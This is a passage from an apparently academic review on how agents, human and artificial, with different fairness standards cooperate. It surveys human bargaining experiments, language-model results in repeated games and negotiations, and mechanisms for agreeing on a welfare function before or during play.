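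Gangadharan and colleagues interpret the gap between 14 and 20 as a limit to self-government, since most groups gave up some total earnings for the sake of equality. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the welfare function. By the egalitarian standard, the six groups that equalised earnings chose correctly and the four that maximised total earnings chose wrongly.

The researchers were puzzled that groups didn't contribute everything and then use rewards to compensate the low-return members, who received about as many rewards as the others. This may be partly because rewards were capped, so nobody could gain more than 20 units a round from them. If everyone contributed fully and the high-return players paid for all the rewards, the high-return players could earn 48 units each and the low-return players 44. The low-return players would earn only about one unit more than under the equal-earnings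 rule, which gives each player about 43 when everyone rewards everyone up to the cap.

The groups that reached agreement also settled on five different rules among them. Each rule was stable within its group, but a member who moved to another group could easily have found the new group's rule unfair, which is a human version of the gap between self-play and cross-play.

### Whether people share a preferred welfare function

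If most people preferred the same welfare function, principals would have an obvious candidate for a common standard. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the utilitarian sum or the Nash product. They described three groups of equal size and three proposals, and asked which proposal was the best compromise. In one example, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts.

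| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. When the two rules disagreed like this, 116 of 216 answers followed the product and 37 followed the sum. When the researchers added charts to make the numbers easier to compare, between 145 and 165 answers followed the product. Without the charts, only 56 of 132 answers were right even when both rules recommended the same proposal, compared with the 44 expected from guessing.

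Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum minus a penalty for inequality, similar to the inequity-averse function in the 2021 agent experiments. At every penalty size where the two measures gave different top proposals, people preferred the one with the highest product. They also preferred it to the proposal that was best for the worst-off group.

This is the best evidence so far for a common preference, but the setting favoured such a finding. The respondents were American adults judging other people's gains, with equal groups and a visible common unit. The word "compromise" may also have led some of them to choose the middle option. When the Lyon students had their own money at stake, ten groups chose the largest total or equal earnings, and only five chose something in between.

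People also care about how an inequality arose, which none of the four welfare functions includes. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. It distinguishes meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck, from libertarians, who accept both, and egalitarians, who accept neither. The meritocratic view is the most common in the Western world, but all three have substantial support. People in different countries disagree mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair.

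AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* describes a study in which participants decided, for example, whether real online workers should receive a bonus for performance or by lottery. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing gains from luck. Views differ even among rich Western countries. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations.

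Two principals could therefore agree on the Nash product and still disagree about a particular split, because one thinks the party who did more of the work should get more. A designer can represent effort by weighting the players unequally, but the principals would then have to agree on the weights.

### Fairness views and self-interest

Reuben and Riedl, citing bargaining research by Babcock, Loewenstein and others, warn that people may interpret fairness principles in their own favour. Their own results on unequal returns fit this, as do the rival rules that players enforced in the feuding experiment. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country. This correlation could arise because people come to approve of the rules that reward them, or because people who believe in merit earn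 more.

Winter and colleagues describe a similar split over performance-related pay. Blue-collar employees thought harmful working conditions should count, while white-collar employees stressed the value they created.

International climate talks involve the same kind of dispute with much more at stake. Gangadharan and colleagues describe how developing countries argued for relative cuts in emissions, pointing to their smaller economies and lower past emissions. Rich countries argued for absolute cuts, noting that some of the largest emitters were developing countries. Several countries declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a replacement. The researchers suggest only that rival norms may have contributed. A country that simply wanted to pay less would have made the same arguments, so we can't tell from the talks which countries were sincere.

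Negotiators often turn to proportional rules. Reuben and Riedl mention that Kyoto set cuts in proportion to 1990 emissions, that the European Union shared out fishing cutbacks by fleet size, and that eurozone members paid into a rescue fund according to their capital in the European Central Bank. Proportionality narrows the disagreement, but the parties must still choose what the shares are proportional to. A different base year for emissions, for instance, would shift the burden from some countries to others.

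Self-interest explains only part of this behavior, though. In Leipzig, only 3 of the 92 proposers, and equally few responders, switched between equality and equity depending on which paid more. In Lyon, high-return players in most groups accepted rules that cost them money. Self-interest seems to influence people most when they already know their role and several respectable rules are available. Developers are usually in that position, since they know whose agent they are building when they choose its standard.

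### From people to artificial agents

Winter and colleagues' condition for a failed deal applies to any two agents with minimum demands. If the demands together exceed what there is to share, no offer will satisfy both agents, whether or not either feels insulted. Feuds don't require anger either, as the two amTFT agents punishing each other in turn showed. Hiding who punished whom may have protected the human groups from feuds, but it can't help when there are only two parties.

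An agent could also use Reuben and Riedl's method to work out which rule a partner enforces. A partner that punishes equal contributions but accepts unequal ones reveals something about its standard. However, the method needs a lot of data, and Reuben and Riedl pooled punishments from many groups to get their estimates.

Rejections in the ultimatum game depend more on human motives. A responder who turns down a low offer in a single exchange gives up money and can't gain anything later. An agent trained only to maximise its own reward would accept any positive offer. This kind of failure would therefore carry over only to agents whose training has given them a standard they will give up reward to defend.

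The newcomers' willingness to adapt is harder to classify. A wish to belong seems an unlikely explanation, because newcomers identified with their groups about 20% less than incumbents did and kept their own views of what was fair. Players generally raised their contributions after being punished and otherwise tended to leave them unchanged. An agent that keeps learning could respond to penalties in the same way. But group identity was part of what distinguished newcomers from incumbents, and the researchers reinforced it by giving each group a colour. Artificial agents would need some other convention for deciding who adapts.

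Talking worked in Lyon even though any player could have earned more in a given round by breaking the agreement. This may be because people are reluctant to go back on their word, and a developer can't assume that an artificial agent will share that reluctance. An agreement in the concert game doesn't depend on it, because both concerts are equilibria and neither player would gain by breaking the agreement alone.

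People also start with a good idea of what others might consider fair. In Utrecht, players guessed their group members' views correctly 56% of the time before playing and 71% afterwards. In Reuben and Riedl's survey, 85% to 97% of first answers matched one of a few familiar rules. Reinforcement learning agents from separate developers don't share such rules unless someone builds them in, though language models may have learned them from human writing.

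## Tests of language models from different developers

Language models from different developers learn from much of the same human writing, so they may have absorbed similar ideas about what is fair. Each developer then trains its models further in its own way, which could make those ideas differ. Most experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measure how willing a model is to cooperate rather than what it counts as cooperation.

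Always cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that a model is willing to cooperate, but not which concert it would choose in the asymmetric concert game. If two players fail to meet in that game, the failure alone doesn't show whether they are selfish or disagree about what counts as cooperation. A selfish player 1 goes to B and a selfish player 2 goes to S, so they get nothing, just like a utilitarian player 1 and an egalitarian player 2.

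### Willingness to cooperate

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The models read the payoffs as text, with neutral letters for the moves. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Average cooperation in these ten games ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

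| Model | Developer | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat, and Gemini 3 Flash almost never cooperates after a defection. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does.

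We can use these figures to estimate how often two copies of a model would cooperate in the long run. If each copy reacts only to the other's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, the rate is q/(1 − p + q). This is 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash, so occasional unprovoked defections would cause a lasting drop in cooperation. The estimate is rough because Affonso pooled the figures across different games and partners, but it is relevant to agents with different standards of cooperation, since each will sometimes see the other's moves as defections.

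A developer's name doesn't reliably predict how its next model will behave. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four versions of Google's Flash models.

Willingness to cooperate also depends on how the experimenter presents the game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed one-shot games inside 1,535 stories about AI risks. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Seven of the paper's fifteen models also appear in Affonso's study, and some behaved very differently in the two studies.

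| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's repeated games | Both sides cooperate in Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Affonso counted a model's own moves against many partners, while Cobben and colleagues counted the stories in which a model cooperated from both sides. That difference can't easily explain why some models score much higher in one study while others score much higher in the other. How the games were presented probably explains part of it. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, pairs chose mutual defection in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas on average.

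If a change in presentation can shift willingness to cooperate this much, it could plausibly also shift a model's standard of cooperation. A developer who measured that standard with abstract payoffs would have to check that the model applied the same standard in other settings, such as a contract negotiation.

### Coordination and bargaining demands

The models in Affonso's study were much more alike in games where they had to coordinate. Their coordination scores, the share of rounds in which the two players made the same choice, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. These scores may not show that the models share conventions, because each score pools six quite different games. One is matching pennies, in which one player wins when the choices match and the other wins when they don't, so a high score isn't desirable there.

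Two of the six are versions of Battle of the Sexes, the older name for Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). As in the symmetric concert game, two principals with different standards could both accept turn-taking, so a failure to coordinate would have a cause other than their different standards.

Affonso also had models play Battle of the Sexes against programs that always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated. A model's responses to these programs could show whether it gives in, insists or takes turns. The paper reports only the pooled scores, but other researchers could extract the responses from the full dataset, which Affonso has published.

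The Nash demand game comes closest to measuring what models think they deserve. Two players each demand a share of 100 tokens without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51% of the tokens. Affonso found that models that cooperated more did not demand less, which suggests that willingness to cooperate and toughness in bargaining are separate traits.

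How much a model demands and how much it cooperates may still be connected at the level of the developer. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano were the least cooperative models in the study. Only 16 of the 25 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against different models. The most capable models played only against fixed programs, once each.

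Low demands aren't evidence of a fairness standard. Two players who each demand 32 tokens leave 36 unclaimed, which no efficient rule would recommend. They may be avoiding the risk of asking for too much. An equal split is also the obvious answer in this game, because the players are in identical positions. To find out which fairness standard a model applies, an experimenter would have to make the positions unequal, for instance by making each token worth three times as much to one player as to the other.

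### Why mixed pairs sometimes do better

Cobben and colleagues come closer to the subject because they scored each pair of choices by several welfare functions. These included the sum of both payoffs (utilitarian), the payoff of the worse-off player (which they call Rawlsian), and the Nash product, which multiplies the players' gains over their lowest payoffs in the game. On average, the models reached the outcome with the largest total payoff in 61% of the stories.

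The choice of welfare function hardly affects the results. All three functions pick the same outcomes in 90% of the stories, and they differ only in Chicken. There, the sum often rates one driver giving way as highly as both swerving, while the other two functions rate both swerving higher. Even in Chicken, the average scores were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.74. Cobben and colleagues left out asymmetric games so that differences in power or information wouldn't obscure the basic dilemma. This also removed most of the situations in which reasonable standards conflict.

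Pairs of different models reached the largest sum in 57% of stories, compared with 63% for pairs of the same model. Most of this gap has little to do with differing standards of cooperation. The largest drop for any game was 13 points, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperative model often met one that defected. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated most and had the largest drop of any model when paired with a different one, at 21 points across all games.

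In Battle of the Sexes, however, mixed pairs did better than identical ones by an average of 6 points. Cobben and colleagues explain that identical models tend to deadlock because each chooses the option that favours its own side, and that mixing models breaks the deadlock.

Two players coordinate only if one insists on its favourite and the other gives way, so pairing models that insist at different rates helps. Suppose one model insists with probability p and another with probability q. Two copies of the first model coordinate with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, while a mixed pair does so with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The mixed pair's probability is higher than the average for the two identical pairs by (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the identical pairs coordinate 18% and 42% of the time, and the mixed pair 66%.

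In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same kind of difference reduces mutual cooperation. Suppose one model cooperates with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3. Two copies of the first both cooperate 81% of the time, two copies of the second 9%, and a mixed pair 27%. The mixed pair's rate is below the 45% average for the two identical pairs. For models that cooperate with probabilities p and q, this gap is (p − q)²/2.

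The gain in Battle of the Sexes would appear even if models from different developers differed only in how often they insist on their preferred outcome, so it isn't evidence that they agree about fairness. For example, GPT-5 Nano coordinated with itself in 23% of the stories, as we would expect if it insisted about 87% of the time. It coordinated with other models 21 percentage points more often.

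Stubbornness can't explain all the results, though. Claude Opus 4.5 coordinated with itself in 68% of the stories and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 66%, but models that choose based only on which option favours them could coordinate in at most 50%. Perhaps both models responded to details that made one option stand out. Both coordinated 9 to 10 percentage points less often with other models, as we would expect if their partners didn't respond to the same details.

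Cobben and colleagues asked each model what it would do in each role and later combined the answers, so the models in the mixed pairs never played each other. This method is reasonable for a one-shot game in which the players know nothing about each other, but it can't show whether a model would adapt to a partner with a different standard or punish it, as the reinforcement learning agents in the 2021 experiments sometimes did.

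### Learning to take turns

In an early study, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games. In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 didn't adapt and chose its preferred option every time, so the players coordinated in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35, but each would have earned 85 if they had taken turns.

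When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from the fifth round on. When it watched two other players play the same game, it did so from the third. But it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves.

The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before each choice, and it began to take turns from the fifth round. If it insisted on its preferred option until then, it would earn 71 points and its partner 65. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played Battle of the Sexes with the model given this prompt coordinated more often and scored higher than those who played with the ordinary model.

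GPT-4's failure to take turns probably didn't come from a disagreement about standards, because none of the four welfare functions ranks always choosing one player's favourite above taking turns. A simple prompt also changed the behaviour, which suggests that it didn't reflect a considered principle.

Later models have improved, though not uniformly. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o play the same game. The copies were almost completely mismatched at first but reached moderate coordination over ten rounds without exchanging messages.

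One-shot games remain harder. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models had to coordinate with a partner identified as a copy of themselves. Several did better than the equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games, especially when both players had to choose the same action. But open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell below it in Battle of the Sexes and in games that required different actions. Knowing that both players reason identically doesn't help them settle which one should give way.

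Predicting a human partner may be harder still. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models before and after the training that makes them useful assistants. The trained versions predicted people's choices better in one-shot games but worse in repeated ones, including Battle of the Sexes. The researchers suggest that this training leads models to predict the behaviour people approve of, rather than the retaliation and adjustment that develop over several rounds. If so, a model could misjudge what a partner counts as cooperation even when trying to infer it, although the study tested only how well models predict choices, not how they play.

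### Messages that don't settle the matter

Talking helped the human groups in Lyon agree on a rule, so it might also help language models, which are good at conversation. Buscemi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in games played in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. They instructed each player to be either cooperative or selfish, and the two players sent each other one message before each round.

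Messages barely helped in Battle of the Sexes and may have hurt. With messages, GPT-4o's coordination improved only slightly over ten rounds and was lower overall than without them. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them, although in Vietnamese it scored as well or better with them. The researchers ran each version of the game only ten times, so the confidence intervals are wide and we can't be sure that messages did any harm.

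The format may be part of the cause, because each player can send only one message before choosing. If both announce their favourite, or both offer to give way, they are no closer to a decision and can't discuss it further. The Lyon groups had several minutes to chat and could agree on one rule for several rounds.

Cobben and colleagues tried a different message, telling models that the other party had promised a particular action. In Chicken, this raised crashes from 6% to 26%, because both sides received such a promise and models often drove straight on when they read that the other driver would swerve. Averaged over all the games, the most effective addition was a note that a trusted mediator recommended a particular action. It raised the share of outcomes with the largest total payoff by 31 percentage points. But the experimenters had already used the Nash product to decide what the mediator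 would recommend. The result shows that models will follow a neutral recommendation, but not whether their principals would accept the mediator's standard.

### Signs of different standards in negotiation

Experiments with richer negotiations give some hints about standards. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.90 to another player. If they swap it for a green chip, the owner gains $0.30 and the other player gains $0.40. Other exchange rates would split the combined $0.70 differently.

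The study compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades they accept and reject. In the game with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gains and language models up to 62%, but they bargained differently. People made seemingly fair offers that others often rejected, while GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of the model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents made self-interested offers that others often rejected, yet achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains across the versions of the game.

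Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups. A generous model might do well among its own copies but badly against a Bayesian agent, which would learn to ask for more. People might reject a model's offers, or a model might accept human offers that other people would refuse. Comparing separate groups would not reveal these outcomes, just as self-play hid the differences between reinforcement learning agents.

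*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested how models divide gains from buying and selling in 160 negotiation tasks. It counted an agreement as efficient if it captured nearly all the available gains. By this measure, 21.2% of Claude's agreements were efficient, compared with 14.5% of GPT-5.4's. But only about 8% of each model's agreements were both efficient and reasonably even. An efficient agreement counted as reasonably even if each side got at least about 28% of the gains. So roughly 40% of Claude's efficient agreements were reasonably even, compared with more than half of GPT-5.4's.

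This could reflect different standards, since a negotiator who cares only about the total has no reason to avoid a lopsided deal. It could equally reflect weak bargaining by one side. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the party with the smaller share thought it was fair or failed to get more.

Models also sometimes divide resources equally without considering whether an equal split makes sense. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes negotiations over shared resources in which the parties had different projects and needed different amounts. The parties asked for identical quantities in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse joint outcome than was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often (15.9%), followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash (12.7%) and GPT-5 Mini (10.7%). The paper interprets equal division as a shortcut that saves the parties from finding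 out what each one needs. If so, a model might stop dividing equally when its partner explains those needs, while an agent firmly committed to equality would not.

A principal's instruction to one agent evidently doesn't determine which standard the pair ends up following. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes negotiations in which one model was told to follow a particular ethical framework and its partner was given no such instruction. The instructed agent scored 5.170 on the corresponding measure when told to be utilitarian and 5.541 when told to be prioritarian (giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off). Negotiations tended towards prioritarian outcomes even under other instructions, and the study suggests that the partner's own leanings may have been responsible.

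*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests something close to an asymmetric repeated game. Two agents repeatedly choose actions that together determine a price, and the experimenters vary how differently the agents value the outcome. The agents still acted alike when the difference was small, even though one of them passed up short-term gains to do so. When the difference was large, each agent abruptly switched to the action with the highest payoff for itself.

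Such a switch could be a problem between models from different developers. If one model stops treating equal behaviour as the norm at a smaller asymmetry than another does, then in some games the first will act selfishly while the second still treats equality as the norm, and the second will treat the first's behaviour as defection. The experiment doesn't test this, but it suggests that a model's standard could depend on the size of the asymmetry, so a single game wouldn't reveal it.

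### Designing a better test

An adequate test would begin with an asymmetric game in which defensible standards recommend different outcomes. The concert game would work, preferably in two versions, one with the original payoffs in dollars and one with player 2's payoffs tripled, giving (4, 3) at B and (2, 6) at S. Together, the two versions would distinguish the main standards from each other and from self-interest.

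| What the model follows | Original payoffs | Player 2's payoffs tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Always B | Always S |
| Equal payoffs | Always S | B four times in five |
| Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky | B half the time | B half the time |
| Own payoff, as player 1 | Always B | Always B |
| Own payoff, as player 2 | Always S | Always S |

Each model should first recommend an outcome as a neutral adviser and then play the game in each role. If it favours B as player 1 and S as player 2, it is probably following its own interests, whatever it recommended as an adviser. Both players should see the same random number each round, so that two models that both want an even mixture of B and S can coordinate on it.

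The experimenter would also have to choose models with similar cooperation rates in a Prisoner's Dilemma presented the same way. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell a clash between standards from a cooperator meeting a defector. The experimenter should keep the wording and the number of rounds the same across pairings and randomize the order of the options. Cobben and colleagues found that shuffling the options lowered scores in simple coordination games by 10.5 points on average, so models that appear to share a standard may only be picking whichever option comes first.

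With these things fixed, the experimenter could vary the partner. Each model would play its own copies, other models from the same developer and models from different developers. Each pair would play many rounds, and each player would see the other's moves. The experimenter could use pairs that agreed as advisers to measure how much failure occurs without a difference in standards, and attribute any further loss in pairs that disagreed to the disagreement. Half of the pairs might exchange messages, with enough time to reply. Testing whether models punish each other would require a second game in which a player can gain by departing from its partner's standard, because nobody gains from a mismatch in the concert game.

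Tests should also vary the principal's instructions. Two companies can deploy the same model, with one telling its copy to maximise the total payoff and the other telling its copy to insist on equal payoffs. A test that compared only models from different developers would miss a disagreement between these two copies.

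## Ways to agree on a standard before or during play

Principals can agree on a standard before they train their agents. If they don't, the agents can compare standards when they meet or try to infer each other's standard during play.

### Agreement before training

In the concert game, the principals would have to agree on how often to choose B, a public random number for scheduling it, and a response to missed nights. In a complex environment, nobody can write down the right joint behaviour, so the principals would have to agree on a welfare function and use training to find the behaviour that maximises it. Both training runs would then need the same inputs, including each party's rewards, the payoffs if cooperation fails, and a model of how the environment works.

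Small differences in the inputs can undo the agreement. Suppose both principals choose the Nash product, but principal 1 thinks an evening at home is worth 1 to player 1, while principal 2 thinks it is worth nothing. Principal 1's agent then aims for B on 75% of nights and principal 2's agent on 50%. Even if both agents use the same public random number to choose, they go to different concerts a quarter of the time. Principal 1 also has a reason to overstate the value of staying home, because a better fallback entitles its agent to more.

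Stastny and colleagues point out that real principals may train on different simulators and that getting people to disclose their preferences honestly has well-known obstacles.

The principals could avoid most of these problems by training a pair of policies together and each deploying one, which would turn every encounter into self-play. But each principal would have to reveal what it wants, and they would have to repeat the process for every new partner and probably after every major update.

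Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, defines a distance between bargaining rules and finds that three well-known ones, the Nash rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and Howard Raiffa's 1953 rule, lie close together. The same measure identifies problematic cases for the utilitarian rule. Raiffa's rule averages the two players' favorite outcomes, treats the average as the new disagreement point, and repeats. In the concert game, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, and Raiffa rules all give (3, 1.5). Principals who disagree only about which of these three rules to use could therefore pick one at random and lose little.

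### When the principals' beliefs differ

The principals could also build a single machine that acts for both of them. If it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, they only have to negotiate the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if the principals have different beliefs, both can expect to do better with weights that change over time than with fixed weights.

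In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either halve it or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

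A robot with constant weights can't carry out this bet. With equal weights, it splits the cake in half whatever it sees, because two halves are worth 40 in total while a whole cake is worth 30. If Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, it gives her the whole cake whatever it sees. Critch proves that under any constant weights, at least one of Alice and Bob expects less than 27.

To be Pareto optimal, a machine that has made observations o must choose the action that maximises

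w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, Pᵢ(o) is the probability that party i assigned to the observations o given the machine's actions, and Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] is the utility party i expects under its own beliefs. The machine gives more weight to the party that predicted its observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, her weight becomes nine times his. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 for halving it.

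The principals could make the same kind of bet in the concert game. Suppose principal 1 is 90% sure that the first night will be wet and principal 2 is 90% sure it will be dry. They could agree to attend B all season if that night is wet and S all season if it is dry. Principal 1 then expects 3.8 a night and principal 2 expects 1.9, compared with 3 and 1.5 from an even split. A reciprocal agent's target would have to include the terms of the bet, because an agent that expected an even split would treat a season of B as a broken agreement.

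The gain exists only in the parties' expectations, because one of them will turn out to be wrong about the weather. If they settled further questions the same way and one party was wrong ten times in a row at these odds, the ratio of their weights would be multiplied by about 3.5 billion, and that party would have practically no influence. A principal might well regret such an agreement and try to leave it.

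Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and calls this assumption critical. In a real negotiation, each would learn something from the other's eagerness to bet. If their beliefs came to match, constant weights would be optimal again.

Critch's result doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that served only player 1 would also be Pareto optimal, so the parties would still have to bargain over the weights. Even after they agree, the weights may not determine a single outcome if the frontier has a straight stretch, as it does in the concert game. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves. He also warns that if bargaining over a shared machine is difficult, the parties are more likely to give up and build separate, competing ones.

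### Announcing acceptable standards

In their 2021 working draft, Stastny and colleagues suggest letting the agents choose a standard after deployment. Each principal decides which welfare functions it can accept and trains an amTFT policy for each one. When two agents meet, they follow a short protocol to choose the standard.

1. Both announce the set of welfare functions they accept.
2. If the sets overlap, a random draw selects one function from the overlap, and both agents play the policies they trained for it.
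3. If the sets don't overlap, each agent plays a default policy.

The draft applies this to the concert game with two functions: the utilitarian sum, which selects B, and the inequity-averse function, which selects S. By default, player 1 plays its utilitarian policy and player 2 plays its inequity-averse one. The average payoffs were as follows.

| | Player 2 accepts only utilitarian | Player 2 accepts only inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
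|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts only inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both functions, they get the even split of (3, 1.5). But this isn't an equilibrium, because player 1 could get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and player 2 could get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one.

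Neither player has a good reason to announce only the function that favours the other side, because accepting both always pays at least as much and sometimes more. With that option set aside, each player can either insist on its favourite function or accept both, and the game has the structure of Chicken. In its two stable outcomes, one player insists and the other is flexible, for payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2). These outcomes correspond to the two concerts, so the players now have to bargain over who will be flexible.

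There is also an equilibrium in which each player randomises, insisting a third of the time and accepting both standards otherwise. Both insist in one encounter out of nine and get nothing. The average payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33), 11% less than if both were always flexible, and the whole loss falls on the pairs in which both insist. These payoffs are still far better than the permanent deadlock between two agents who each accept only one standard.

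Flexibility carries no such risk in pure coordination, where a player who accepts both options gets the full payoff whatever its partner announces.

The draft mentions two further problems with the protocol. First, a random draw between efficient outcomes can be inefficient. If Alice and Bob drew lots for the whole cake, each would expect 15, while halving it would give each 20. Second, the agents may want different odds. Player 1 would like the draw to favour the utilitarian function, and giving each function an equal chance doesn't settle the odds fairly. If the overlap contained three functions that select B and one that selects S, B would be chosen three quarters of the time. The draft suggests that offers and counter-offers might narrow down the possible outcomes.

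### Combining two standards into one outcome

The announcement protocol fails if there is no standard that all the agents accept. Economists working on meta-bargaining have designed procedures that derive an outcome from two different bargaining rules. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) traces the field to van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). Van Damme's procedure repeatedly discards outcomes that give a player more than its own rule did. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that this procedure doesn't always reach the Pareto frontier, and proposed a modified version.

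Another approach is to improve the disagreement point in stages until it reaches the frontier, as Anbarci and Yi (1992) do in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*. *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) also works in stages, using the average of the outcomes that the two rules select. In the concert game, a utilitarian player 1 proposes (4, 1) and an egalitarian player 2 proposes (2, 2). The average, (3, 1.5), is already on the frontier, so the players can implement it with a shared coin toss between the two proposals.

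Under the averaging mechanism, two agents that each insist on their favourite concert get an even split instead of nothing. But they have no reason to be sincere about fairness. Naeve-Steinweg proves that each player always does best by naming the rule that gives it everything it can get. When both do so, the result is a step-by-step version of Raiffa's rule. Since the mechanism is designed for greedy announcements and averages them, a selfish agent can't exploit a flexible one by pretending to have a standard.

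The principals must commit to a mechanism in advance, and different mechanisms favour different splits. Trockel's *A Universal Meta Bargaining Realization of the Nash Solution* supports the Nash rule with a game in which players can name any bargaining rule. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) does the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* includes a mechanism under which only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every game.

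In the concert game, the egalitarian rule gives (2, 2) and the others give (3, 1.5), so principal 1 would prefer the averaging mechanism and principal 2 the egalitarian one. Arguing over mechanisms still lowers the stakes, because player 1 stands to lose 1 point instead of 2, and player 2 stands to lose 0.5 instead of 1.

### Changing standards during play

Agents that can't exchange announcements may still be able to adjust to what they see. Stastny and colleagues define a norm formally as

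N = (C₁, C₂, p₁, p₂, R₁, R₂),

where Cᵢ is the set of policies by which player i complies, pᵢ is a rule that reads the history of play and returns "true" if it calls for punishment, and Rᵢ is the set of punishing policies. An agent follows the norm if it plays a policy from Cᵢ while pᵢ returns "false" and one from Rᵢ while it returns "true". In the concert game, one norm is that both players always go to B and respond to a deviation by continuing to go to B. Another norm does the same with S.

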